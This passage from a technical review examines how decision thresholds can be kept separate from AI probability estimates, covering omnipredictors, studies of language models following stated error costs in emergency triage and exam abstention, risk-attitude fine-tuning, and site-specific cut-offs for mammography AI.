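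Gopalan and colleagues built their omnipredictors with multicalibration, which came from research on fairness. It calibrates the reports within many overlapping groups, or more generally ensures that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(y-p(x))\mid p(x)\big]=0$$

for every function *g* in a chosen collection. This means that among patients with the same report, no function in the collection is still correlated with the outcome. The linear model in the blood-test example fails this condition. Patients A and B had the same report, but among patients with their reading, a larger spread meant a higher risk. A multicalibration algorithm looks for leftover patterns of this kind, uses them to revise the reports and repeats until it finds no more. By then, no rule in the class can gain much by treating patients with the same report differently, whatever the costs.

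The original theorem covers convex losses. For referrals, it matters that a predictor multicalibrated for a class of scores may do worse than rules that apply a cut-off to those scores. Later work covers cut-offs directly. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) uses the fact that, apart from minor technicalities, every bounded proper loss is a mixture of simple threshold losses. Each threshold loss assigns a loss of θ to a false positive and 1 − θ to a false negative, matching the error costs of a user with a threshold of θ. A predictor that does well for every cost ratio therefore does well for every bounded proper loss.

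### How much data an omnipredictor needs

Gibbs and Tibshirani show that serving every user as well as possible amounts to learning the true probability for every patient. With ten inputs, and assuming only that risk changes smoothly with them, halving the worst-case error can take about 4,000 times as much data. Aiming only to do as well as a limited benchmark class avoids this problem.

Two papers from 2025 found that, within such a class, serving every user takes hardly more data than serving one. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim proved this in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* for a very broad family of losses that includes all the bounded proper ones. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that multicalibration needs strictly more data than omniprediction. Multicalibration has two conflicting requirements. Checking calibration takes many patients with the same report, which is easier when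 the model reports only a few distinct values, but removing every leftover pattern requires finer distinctions between patients.

| Goal | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| The best rule for one user | 4 times |
| Omniprediction (both 2025 papers) | 4 times |
| Multicalibration | At least 5.7 times |
| Omniprediction with the more practical algorithm of Okoroafor and colleagues | 16 times |
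| Omniprediction with a 2023 method | About 1,000 times |

*These figures ignore slowly growing logarithmic factors.*

Okoroafor and colleagues avoid the extra loss of accuracy by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition, proper calibration. Full calibration counts the error at every reported value, so many small errors can add up to a large total. Proper calibration limits only the net error among reports above any cut-off and among those below it. If reports are slightly too high at 12%, too low at 13%, too high at 14% and so on, most of these errors cancel on either side of any cut-off. Proper calibration is enough for omniprediction when combined with a check that no rule in the class is correlated with the remaining errors over the whole population.

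Other researchers have also defined calibration by the decisions it supports. Kleinberg and others introduced U-calibration in 2023. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, it requires a sequence of forecasts to keep losses low under all proper loss functions at once. Hu and Wu's 2024 version is stricter because it also measures whether users would have gained by switching to a different action whenever they saw a particular forecast. Both are easier to achieve than full calibration when forecasts arrive one at a time, but neither uses information about individual cases, so they do not produce omnipredictors by themselves.

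### What the algorithms return

Okoroafor and colleagues obtain a randomised predictor, which reports a probability by drawing one of many simple predictors at random, so two identical patients could receive different numbers. The guarantee holds on average over these draws, but a doctor would find it hard to explain why running the same test results again gave a different risk. Okoroafor and colleagues left open whether the randomness is necessary.

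Gibbs and Tibshirani showed that they can, at least for proper losses. Their method trains a separate rule for each of many thresholds, then combines the rules into one probability. Suppose there are only two rules, for thresholds of 10% and 40%. If both place a patient above their thresholds, the combined report is above 40%. If both place the patient below, it is below 10%. If they place the patient above 10% but below 40%, the report is between the two. The rules conflict only when the 40% rule places a patient above 40% and the 10% rule places the same patient below 10%. The method then checks how often such patients were ill in the data and puts the report in the matching range. In tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, this method and the randomised approach had similar errors, and both did better than methods based on multicalibration.

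The training here accounts for the costs of error by using a range of thresholds rather than one user's choice. Designers can therefore keep a reported probability independent of any particular attitude to risk and still consider how people will use it.

The guarantee still depends on the class of rules and on the population. An omnipredictor that matches the best linear rule for every user may be poor if all linear rules are poor. It protects users against a change in costs but not a change in patients. A screening programme that adopted a hospital's omnipredictor could apply its own threshold, but only after correcting the probabilities for its lower base rate.

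## Ways to give one model each user's costs

Users who share an estimate still have their own decisions to make, and many people ask a language model to decide for them. The system then needs information about how bad each error would be. Users can state these costs in the prompt, or developers can apply a threshold to the model's probability in ordinary code or fine-tune an attitude to risk into the model. A hybrid design has a documented default that users can override. For a new user, the simplest design needs only one sentence of the prompt changed, but a fine-tuned model may need retraining.

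### Stating the costs in the prompt

The emergency triage study by Yamin and colleagues is the most detailed test of the first design. It used patient descriptions written by doctors, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The researchers ran six models at three levels of reasoning each, for a total of 18 configurations. The models were GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek.

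The researchers asked the model for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. In one prompt, they asked only how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or actions. In another, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department. In further prompts, they asked for the same decision but gave a cost ratio between 1/100 and 100 and told the model to minimise the expected cost.

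Comparing the two kinds of answer reveals the cost ratio that best explains a model's decisions. The usual method is a logistic choice model, which allows for some inconsistency:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{refer})}{\Pr(\text{wait})}=p\,c_{FN}-(1-p)\,c_{FP}.$$

The right side is the expected cost of waiting minus the expected cost of referring. It is zero at the threshold $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, where the model is equally likely to refer or wait. If the best fit is $c_{FN}=18$ and $c_{FP}=2$, the model's threshold is 10% and its cost ratio is 9. It then refers about 98% of patients whose risk it puts at 30%, and about 27% of those whose risk it puts at 5%.

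When the prompt gave no costs, the recovered ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies. They differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99, so a hospital that replaced one with another could unintentionally change how strongly it avoids missed emergencies.

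Those AUROCs come from 576 cases, only 64 of them clear emergencies. Each description has 16 versions, so those 64 cases cover just four different emergencies. A larger set of 1,248 cases includes 640 labeled as emergencies, many of which doctors considered urgent but not certain to need emergency care. On this set, the high-reasoning versions in the main comparison had AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.94, which are probably a better guide to how well they rank patients.

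Stating a ratio usually moved decisions in the intended direction, but some configurations followed it much more closely than others.

| Configuration | Response to the stated cost ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Barely changed their thresholds |
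| Claude models at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios |

Giving the models a probability threshold in place of a cost ratio produced similar results. Across configurations and prompts, a single recovered ratio generally explained 80% to 100% of decisions.

This is good evidence that capable models can adapt their decisions to a new user. It doesn't show that their estimates stay fixed when they do, because all the probabilities came from prompts without costs. If a stated ratio of 10 made a model both lower its threshold and change its internal estimate, the recovered ratio would combine the two effects. The costs did change the reported probabilities in the code review experiment described earlier. A user who needs only a referral decision may not mind, but one who also wants the probability should ask for it separately.

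### The ChatGPT Health result

Yamin and colleagues took their cases from Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues' evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released in early 2026. In that evaluation, the service recommended emergency care for only 48% of the clear emergencies. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. It also sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily.

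These figures could reflect poor medical judgement or a high threshold for referral. The other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies with no stated costs, but they referred 12% to 28% of the patients who were not emergencies. Which model is better depends on the cost ratio. On the 576 cases, ChatGPT Health missed about 33 emergencies and made about 51 unnecessary referrals. A model that caught all 64 emergencies and referred 28% of the other patients would make about 143 unnecessary referrals. It would be better for anyone who considers a missed emergency more than 2.8 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which presumably includes most doctors.

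The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told the model that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, the share rose by roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of the service's poor performance.

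The researchers caution that the threshold does not explain the whole gap. The service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, and it may not have applied any single cost ratio consistently. They also could not reproduce the service exactly, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and its system prompt and safeguards are not public. The result supports stating costs in the prompt, but it does not reliably show what went wrong in the product.

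### When models ignore the stated costs

Other researchers found that models barely responded to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduced a test called RiskEval, in which a model can either answer an exam question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with confidence *c* in its answer should therefore respond only if

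$$c-(1-c)\lambda\ge0,\quad\text{or}\quad c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a model should answer when it is at least 50% confident, and if the penalty is 100, it should require about 99%. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, on questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference.

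Their average stated confidence also stayed flat as the penalty rose. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an estimate that doesn't depend on the costs of error, but rises and falls can cancel out in an average, as Grok's did in the code review experiment.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found a similar failure and looked for its cause. In their most extreme test, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Six models refused only 6% to 42% of graduate science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a plain gamble that had four options and the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could do the calculation, but usually failed to apply it when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer.

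Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three calls, in which the model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence in the answer, and finally used that estimate to decide whether to submit the answer. When a wrong answer lost 8 points, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt hardly helped (−3.43). Even the improved score was well below the 0 a model would get by refusing every question. At low penalties, separate calls lowered the scores because the models still refused some questions that were worth a guess.

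The different tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the triage study. A triage model judges a patient and chooses between two actions. In the exam tests, a model has to produce an answer, judge whether it is right and decide whether to give it. GPT-5-mini followed stated costs in triage when it used reasoning, but hardly responded to penalties in RiskEval. This suggests that the task caused the difference, although the model's reasoning settings may also have differed between the two studies.

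Reasoning helped GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models follow the stated ratio in triage, but not enough in the exam tests. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V3.2's decisions agreed with its own stated confidence in 18% of cases without reasoning and 12% with it. Two reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with separate calls. The choice of model matters too, and newer models may cope better than the ones Wu and colleagues used, which were mostly from 2024, such as GPT-4o. No study varied the task, model and amount of reasoning together, so a new user needs to test whether a model follows stated costs on their own task.

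Stating the costs can fail on medical tasks too. In an earlier study of diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout a third option, deferring the decision, which added a second cost ratio, between deferring and a false positive. Stating the costs usually moved the models' decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough, and it sometimes moved them the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target.

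A user also can't find out a model's default costs by asking for them. When Yamin and colleagues asked each model which costs it would use, its answer predicted 24% to 58% of its decisions, while picking one of the three actions at random would predict about 33%. The costs recovered from the decisions themselves explained 61% to 82%. The models usually overstated how much more weight they gave a missed diagnosis than a false alarm, so a hospital that relied on their answers would expect more caution than it got.

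### Applying a threshold in code

The second design uses the model only to estimate the probability. The prompt leaves out the user's costs, and the model doesn't have to apply them because a line of code does so by comparing the estimate with a cut-off.

If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the user can calculate the cut-off from the cost ratio. Otherwise, the user can test cut-offs on local cases that experts have reviewed, as described earlier, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose two clinics see similar patients, and doctors have reviewed 1,000 of those patients' cases.

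| Model's report | Patients | Emergencies | Share who are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| 0.30 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The reports are much too high, but they rank the groups correctly. A clinic with a cost ratio of 19 should refer everyone with a report of 0.30 or more, at a total cost of 435. If it applied the formula's threshold of 0.05 to the raw reports, it would refer all 1,000 patients, at a cost of 915. A clinic with a cost ratio of 4 should refer everyone with a report of 0.60 or more, at a cost of 195. Using the formula's threshold of 0.20 would raise its cost to 345. Both clinics can find their cut-offs from the same reviewed cases, and a third could do the same without running the model again.

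This works despite the miscalibration because a referral depends only on whether a patient falls above or below the cut-off. Yamin and colleagues make the same point about the triage models. They suggest that a hospital could supply a modest sample of reviewed cases and a target cost ratio, and let software find the cut-off.

The approach fails when the model ranks patients badly, because moving a cut-off does not change their order. It also fails when the relationship between the model's reports and the actual risk changes. If an update made the model report 0.30 for patients who used to get 0.60, the second clinic would stop referring a group in which almost a quarter were emergencies. A reworded prompt or a different population could also change this relationship, so users have to repeat the search for a cut-off from time to time.

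The weaker configurations in the triage study gave many patients nearly the same probability, which leaves fewer useful cut-offs to choose from. The choice of cut-off also depends on how reviewers classify uncertain cases. Counting these as emergencies raised the number of emergencies in the triage data from 192 to 640 of the 1,248 cases, and a cut-off based on the second count would lead to more referrals at the same cost ratio. The researchers also appear to have chosen and scored each cut-off on the same cases, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results on new patients.

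RiskEval shows both the value of applying a threshold in code and the risk of taking that threshold straight from the formula. Wang and colleagues applied the cut-off λ/(1 + λ) to each model's stated confidence without correcting that confidence. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties (λ) of 10 or more, divided by 1 + λ so that large penalties do not dominate.

| Model | Average confidence | Model decides | Code decides |
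|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The code improved all ten models' scores, including the five not shown, but every score was still below zero, the score for abstaining from every question. The models were too confident, so even a strict cut-off let through too many wrong answers. A search on reviewed questions could have found a stricter cut-off or shown that abstaining was best. On GPQA Diamond, an easier set of science questions, the formula raised all ten models' average scores across every penalty, and nine of those averages were above zero.

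Giving the model its own probability estimate and letting it decide is not equivalent to applying a threshold in code. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues added each model's earlier estimate to the decision prompt. The decisions became more consistent, and the recovered costs explained 85% to 100% of them, but those costs also changed because the models became less willing to defer. The study also supports leaving costs out of the probability prompt, since estimates from a plain question did better on tests of consistency with the model's decisions than estimates from prompts that stated costs.

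A well-chosen cut-off protects investors less. An investor can use one to decide whether to sell a bond, but deciding how much of an asset to buy requires the forecast itself, because the portfolio formula given earlier depends on the forecast's size. A developer who codes that formula has to recalibrate the forecasts first.

### Fine-tuning the attitude to risk

Developers can instead train the model to act on a chosen attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for choices between portfolios. They first measured twelve models' default attitudes to risk. All were risk-averse, but to degrees that varied almost fourfold, so two advisers using different models could give clients different portfolios from the same information.

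The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to value each portfolio at

$$V=\mu-\beta R,$$

where μ is the expected return, *R* measures risk and β sets how much the model dislikes it. For each pair of portfolios, training moved the log-odds of choosing the first towards a multiple of the difference between their values. Nobody had to label the right choices by hand, because the formula supplied them.

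| Version of the model | Target β | Recovered β |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | 0.009 |
| Nearly neutral to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 |
| Moderately averse to risk | 0.0045 | 0.00456 |

The recovered values come from pairs the model had not seen in training. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both are slightly outside the intervals implied by their reported standard errors. The differences are too small to matter much in practice. Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to favour an option because of its position in the list. But in the moderately averse version, adding a clearly inferior third portfolio affected the choice between the other two more than before.

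Moving this design from retail to institutional clients requires a new target and another round of training. The experiment tested only the model's choices, not its estimates, because each prompt gave the expected return and volatility. An adviser that forecasts returns from news or company accounts might learn to make bolder choices partly by making more optimistic forecasts, and this test would not detect that.

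There is some evidence that training on choices can have such an effect. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, which also trained models to match target attitudes, gave several of them a questionnaire about risky activities. The model trained to be the most risk-seeking was the most willing to take financial risks, but it also rated risks as less serious than the other models did. The ratings are not probabilities, so nobody can check them against outcomes. Still, a user of a model trained this way should not assume that only its preferences have changed.

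Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model to take an attitude to risk as an input. This input, α, is the share of outcomes, starting from the worst, that are averaged to score the model. If a model's ten possible responses have quality scores from 1 to 10, α = 1 averages all ten and gives 5.5, while α = 0.2 averages only the two worst and gives 1.5. A small α therefore trains the model to avoid rare but very bad responses.

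A small added network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters, which makes the model about 1% larger. The researchers trained it at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at four values in between. The table gives results for a 70-million-parameter model on two tasks, avoiding harmful responses and writing positive film reviews. Each score is an average over the worst responses, with α setting the share included, and higher is better.

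| Model | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| One model trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| α stated in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

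The adjustable model came close to the separately trained ones at every setting. On the harm task, though, the model trained only for the most cautious setting did almost as well throughout, so adjusting α brought little benefit. Adjusting α helped more on the film reviews, where the cautious model did noticeably worse at α = 0.8. Prompting did poorly partly because that version had no safety training.

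This design would make it easy to transfer the model to a new user whose attitude is within the tested range. But Liu and colleagues measured the quality of generated text, not probabilities, so they did not check whether changing α changes a model's estimates. α also does not correspond to a cost ratio, so a screening programme that considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm has no formula for converting that judgement into a value of α. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of setting to future work. The training study by Yamin and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to what an advisory model needs because it tested both the estimate and the choice as the costs changed.

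### A default that users can override

Many users will not state any costs. When they don't, Yamin and colleagues recommend that the system either ask for them or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. A hybrid applies such a default and lets users replace it with their own costs.

The default is easier to override if it is a number in the software than if it is trained into the model's weights. After the cautious fine-tuning by Ouyang and colleagues, Mistral-7B staked nothing on a bet even when the researchers told it to love risk. The Claude models in the triage study also responded only partly to extreme cost ratios. A developer who trains a default into the model should therefore test whether instructions can still override it. The developer could also provide an override by training the model to use an adjustable input, as Liu and colleagues did.

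Users also need a record of what the default includes. For example, someone who sees only the blood culture software's threshold of 0.3 cannot tell that its class weights add further caution. A useful record would give the cost ratio, the threshold that implements it, any weighting used in training, the cases used to set the threshold, and the version of the model and prompt.

Liu and colleagues advise developers in high-stakes fields to limit users to a tested range of settings and to log each choice. The same advice suits cost ratios. A developer might have enough reviewed cases to support ratios from 1 to 20 but almost none near the 1% threshold that a ratio of 99 requires. The software could then warn anyone who chooses 99, or request more local cases. None of these studies tested a complete hybrid in real use, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts.

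The table applies the four designs to two earlier examples. In the first, a model moves from a hospital with a cost ratio of 19 to a screening programme with a ratio of 4. In the second, a model moves from retail investors with a risk aversion of 5 to an institution with a risk aversion of 2. The screening programme must also account for its lower base rate, whichever design it uses.

| Design | Hospital to screening | Retail to institution | Main weakness |
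|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in the prompt | Replace 19 with 4, then test the decisions on screening cases | Replace 5 with 2, then test the portfolio choices | The model may ignore the new costs or follow them only partly |
| Threshold or formula in code | Choose a new cut-off from reviewed screening cases | Recalibrate the forecasts, then use 2 in the portfolio formula | An update or a new population can make the cut-off or the correction wrong |
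| Fine-tuning | Train again, or change the input if the model has one and tests cover the new setting | The same | Training may change the estimates as well as the choices |
| Default with an override | Replace the default of 19 with 4 and use the matching cut-off | Replace the default of 5 with 2 | Any caution missing from the record remains after the override |

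## What it costs to leave the threshold to the user

With a separable design, users have to choose the threshold themselves, whereas a model with built-in caution comes with that choice already made. Even where separation doesn't reduce accuracy, choosing a threshold requires knowledge, local data and supervision, and someone has to be responsible for the choice.

### Users who do not know their costs

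The threshold formula needs a cost ratio, and many users have never worked out theirs. In tuberculosis, for example, doctors often have to decide on treatment before a test can confirm the disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews five studies of the probability at which doctors would start treatment. In two of these studies, researchers asked health workers for a threshold and also calculated one from the harms of the disease and of the treatment.

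| Health workers | Stated threshold | Cost ratio it implies | Calculated threshold | Cost ratio it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 in Rwanda | 52.5% | 0.9 | 2.7% to 11.9% | 36 to 7 |
| 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 25% | 3 | 2.0% to 5.9% | 49 to 16 |

Taken literally, the Rwandan answer means that treating someone without tuberculosis is slightly worse than leaving a patient with tuberculosis untreated, which few doctors would defend. A third study asked clinicians in South Africa about imaginary patients who had HIV and a stated probability of tuberculosis. The clinicians' choices implied a threshold of 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and 79.6% for a stable one. Some of that gap is sensible, because a stable patient can more safely wait for a test.

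The health workers seem to have known most of what is needed to calculate a threshold, even though users' own thresholds can be ten times too high. In Rwanda, their estimates of the harms gave a threshold of 2.8%, and estimates from the medical literature gave 2.7%. The gap appeared when they combined the harms into a single number. A developer might protect patients better by building a calculated threshold into the model than by relying on one the users choose, but software can also calculate the threshold from users' estimates of each harm.

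The calculation may also leave out things that matter to doctors. Adding financial cost and the regret of harming someone through needless treatment raised the Rwandan figure from 2.8% to 11.9%. Whether regret should count is a value judgement. A developer who builds caution into the model has to make the same judgement, usually with less knowledge of the clinic.

Some thresholds are less uncertain than these. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians' treatment threshold was 62.8% before they saw a home test result and 59.4% afterwards. Clinics can also infer thresholds from past decisions. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) derived doctors' thresholds from the treatments those doctors recommended, because doctors are poor at estimating the probabilities.

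### Comparing models without an exact threshold

Users who know their threshold only roughly can still choose between models with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and colleagues introduced in 2006. It calculates the net benefit of each model over a range of thresholds. For *n* people and a threshold of *t*,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives. The last fraction equals 1/*r*, so for a user with a cost ratio of 99, 99 false positives cancel out one true positive. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* notes that a perfect model's net benefit equals the share of people who have the outcome.

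A breast screening programme in Aberdeen provides the numbers for an example. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a test there of Mia, a commercial program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. The test covered 45,444 screens, and routine screening had found cancer in 303 of them. With cut-offs adjusted to the site, Mia would have recalled 5,896 women for further tests, including 277 of the 303 with cancer. The other 5,619 recalls count as false positives. For a user who would recall women at a risk of 1%, the net benefit is

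$$\frac{277}{45{,}444}-\frac{5{,}619}{45{,}444}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx0.0048.$$

This is as good as finding 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women with no unnecessary recalls. The next table compares Mia with the first human reader of each mammogram.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Mia | First human reader | Recall everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 99 | 4.8 | 5.3 | −3.4 |
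| 5% | 19 | −0.4 | 3.2 | −45.6 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 women. The reader's figures assume about 2,180 false positives, calculated from the published rates.*

A programme that places its threshold somewhere between 1% and 5% can prefer the human reader without choosing an exact number. The human reader and the model are equal at a threshold of about 0.46%, where a programme would accept 215 unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer. If a programme's range of reasonable thresholds includes 0.46%, it has to weigh unnecessary recalls against missed cancers more carefully.

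The comparison puts Mia at a disadvantage because it counts only cancers that routine screening found, with this reader's help. Mia would also have recalled 47 women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. If further tests had found all 47 cancers and the reader had flagged none of them, the figure of 215 would fall to about 54.

### Validation at every site

The table shows Mia's performance at one operating point, the threshold at which a model flags a case. A developer who offers a single operating point needs the model to be accurate only near that threshold, whereas an adjustable model has to be accurate across the range of thresholds users might choose. Suppose a developer wants to measure the true risk at a threshold to within a fifth of the threshold's value, with 95% confidence. By the margin-of-error formula given earlier, the number of people needed with reports near the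 threshold is about 96 times the cost ratio. A ratio of 4 requires about 380 people, a ratio of 49 requires about 4,700, and checking ratios of 4, 9, 19 and 49 requires about 7,800 in total. A developer who already supports a ratio of 49 would need about two thirds more people to add the other three. A developer who supports only a ratio of 4 would need about 20 times as many people to offer all four.

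Validating a threshold takes real work, but sites would still need to do it with a fixed operating point. The same score can mean a different risk on another machine, so a fixed cut-off may recall very different numbers of women. In Aberdeen, the vendor's preset cut-off of 0.1117 would have recalled 48.3% of women. After the vendor set a new one using 16,204 local screens, the recall rate jumped again whenever a mammography machine received a software upgrade. Monthly rates were 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it, although Mia had not changed and the human reader's recall rate stayed much the same. The overall rate came down to 13.0% only when each software version had its own cut-off.

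Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026) ran it in the background at two screening services, with cut-offs based on data from about 2016. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked mammograms about as well as before, so the researchers moved the cut-offs, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed for rates within two percentage points of the human readers, who now recalled 4.7% at both services. The system missed that target at the second service.

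Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. A programme that matches its readers' recall rate copies their existing caution without checking the risk at which it recalls women. The researchers suggest that a calibration model might make it easier to set cut-offs consistently across sites, which would be a step towards a separable design.

One screening programme may need a different cut-off for each make of machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes. A single cut-off of 23 flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines, where it missed 12 of 33 cancers that screening had found. Using cut-offs of 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips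 and 30 for GE reduced the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the number missed among those 33 cancers from 12 to 8.

The Swiss improvement may shrink on new data because the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms. They also set the cut-offs with the Youden index, which here implies a cost ratio of about 173 that nobody chose.

Updates to the AI program can also change what a fixed cut-off does. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the program Transpara on 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. The share of all examinations with a score of 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The newer version is an improvement, but a screening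 programme that had tested its cut-off on the older one would need to test it again.

One operating point would not suit every programme, even on identical machines. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, American practices recall about 10% to 12% of women in each round, while organised European programmes generally aim for 3% to 7%. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* attributes such differences partly to how many false positives each country accepts to find one more cancer.

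Small sites may be unable to adjust a threshold alone. The Aberdeen researchers warn that many centres lack the data or the technical skill, and propose national datasets to help. In a later study at their own site, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), the vendor recommended recalibrating Mia first, but the team lacked the time and faced governance constraints. It instead reused the old cut-offs and paused changes to the mammography machines.

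That study also illustrates a compromise in which the vendor sets a few operating points and each site picks one. The team used Mia to find women whom two human readers had decided not to recall, and sent their mammograms for another human review. At one operating point, this led to 55 more recalls and 11 more cancers found among 10,889 women. A stricter setting would have led to about 46 more recalls and 10 more cancers found. Choosing between them means deciding whether finding one more cancer is worth about eight unnecessary recalls, a question that is easier to discuss than a probability threshold. But a difference of one cancer is too small to give a reliable ratio, so a vendor would need much more data before describing the settings to users this way.

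### Reckless thresholds

Some users may choose a threshold that suits them but harms other people. A clinic that receives a fixed payment per patient saves money by referring fewer of them, but the patients suffer if an illness is missed. Other users may not understand the setting. Built-in caution helps in both cases because it still applies when users never look at the settings or would choose them badly.

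The tuberculosis figures show how this could work. Suppose the right threshold is 2%, but a doctor treats only patients whose reported risk is at least 25%. If the model has a weight of 16, that doctor will start treatment at a true risk of 2%. But the same weight affects other doctors differently.

| Threshold the doctor applies | True risk at treatment, with a weight of 16 | True risk at treatment, with honest estimates and a maximum threshold of 2% |
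|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 6.5% | 2% |
| 25% | 2% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.13% | 2% |

The hidden weight corrects one doctor, only partly corrects another, and leads a third, who was already right, to treat far too many people. A maximum threshold corrects the first two and doesn't affect the third. It also leaves the estimate unchanged for anyone who needs it for another decision.

A limit on the user's threshold works only if the software controls the action or someone checks what users do, since a doctor who sees an uninflated estimate of 10% can still decline to treat. An inflated estimate might persuade that doctor, until the doctor learned to discount it. A limit can also block users who have good reasons for a higher threshold, such as a clinic whose patients tolerate the drugs badly, so the system needs a procedure for exceptions.

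Financial regulation already protects inexperienced clients in this way. The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, distinguishes retail clients from professional ones. A firm that gives advice must check that a product suits the client's knowledge, finances and goals, but it may assume that a professional client has the necessary knowledge. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority limited how much retail clients could bet on price movements with borrowed money through contracts for difference, to 30 times their own stake for major currencies and twice their stake for cryptocurrencies. National regulators later adopted permanent versions of these limits, which do not apply to professional clients.

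American rules make a similar distinction. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in the best interest of retail customers when they recommend an investment. For an institutional client, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, lets a broker rely on the client's judgement if the broker reasonably believes the client can assess the risks and the client confirms that it is deciding independently.

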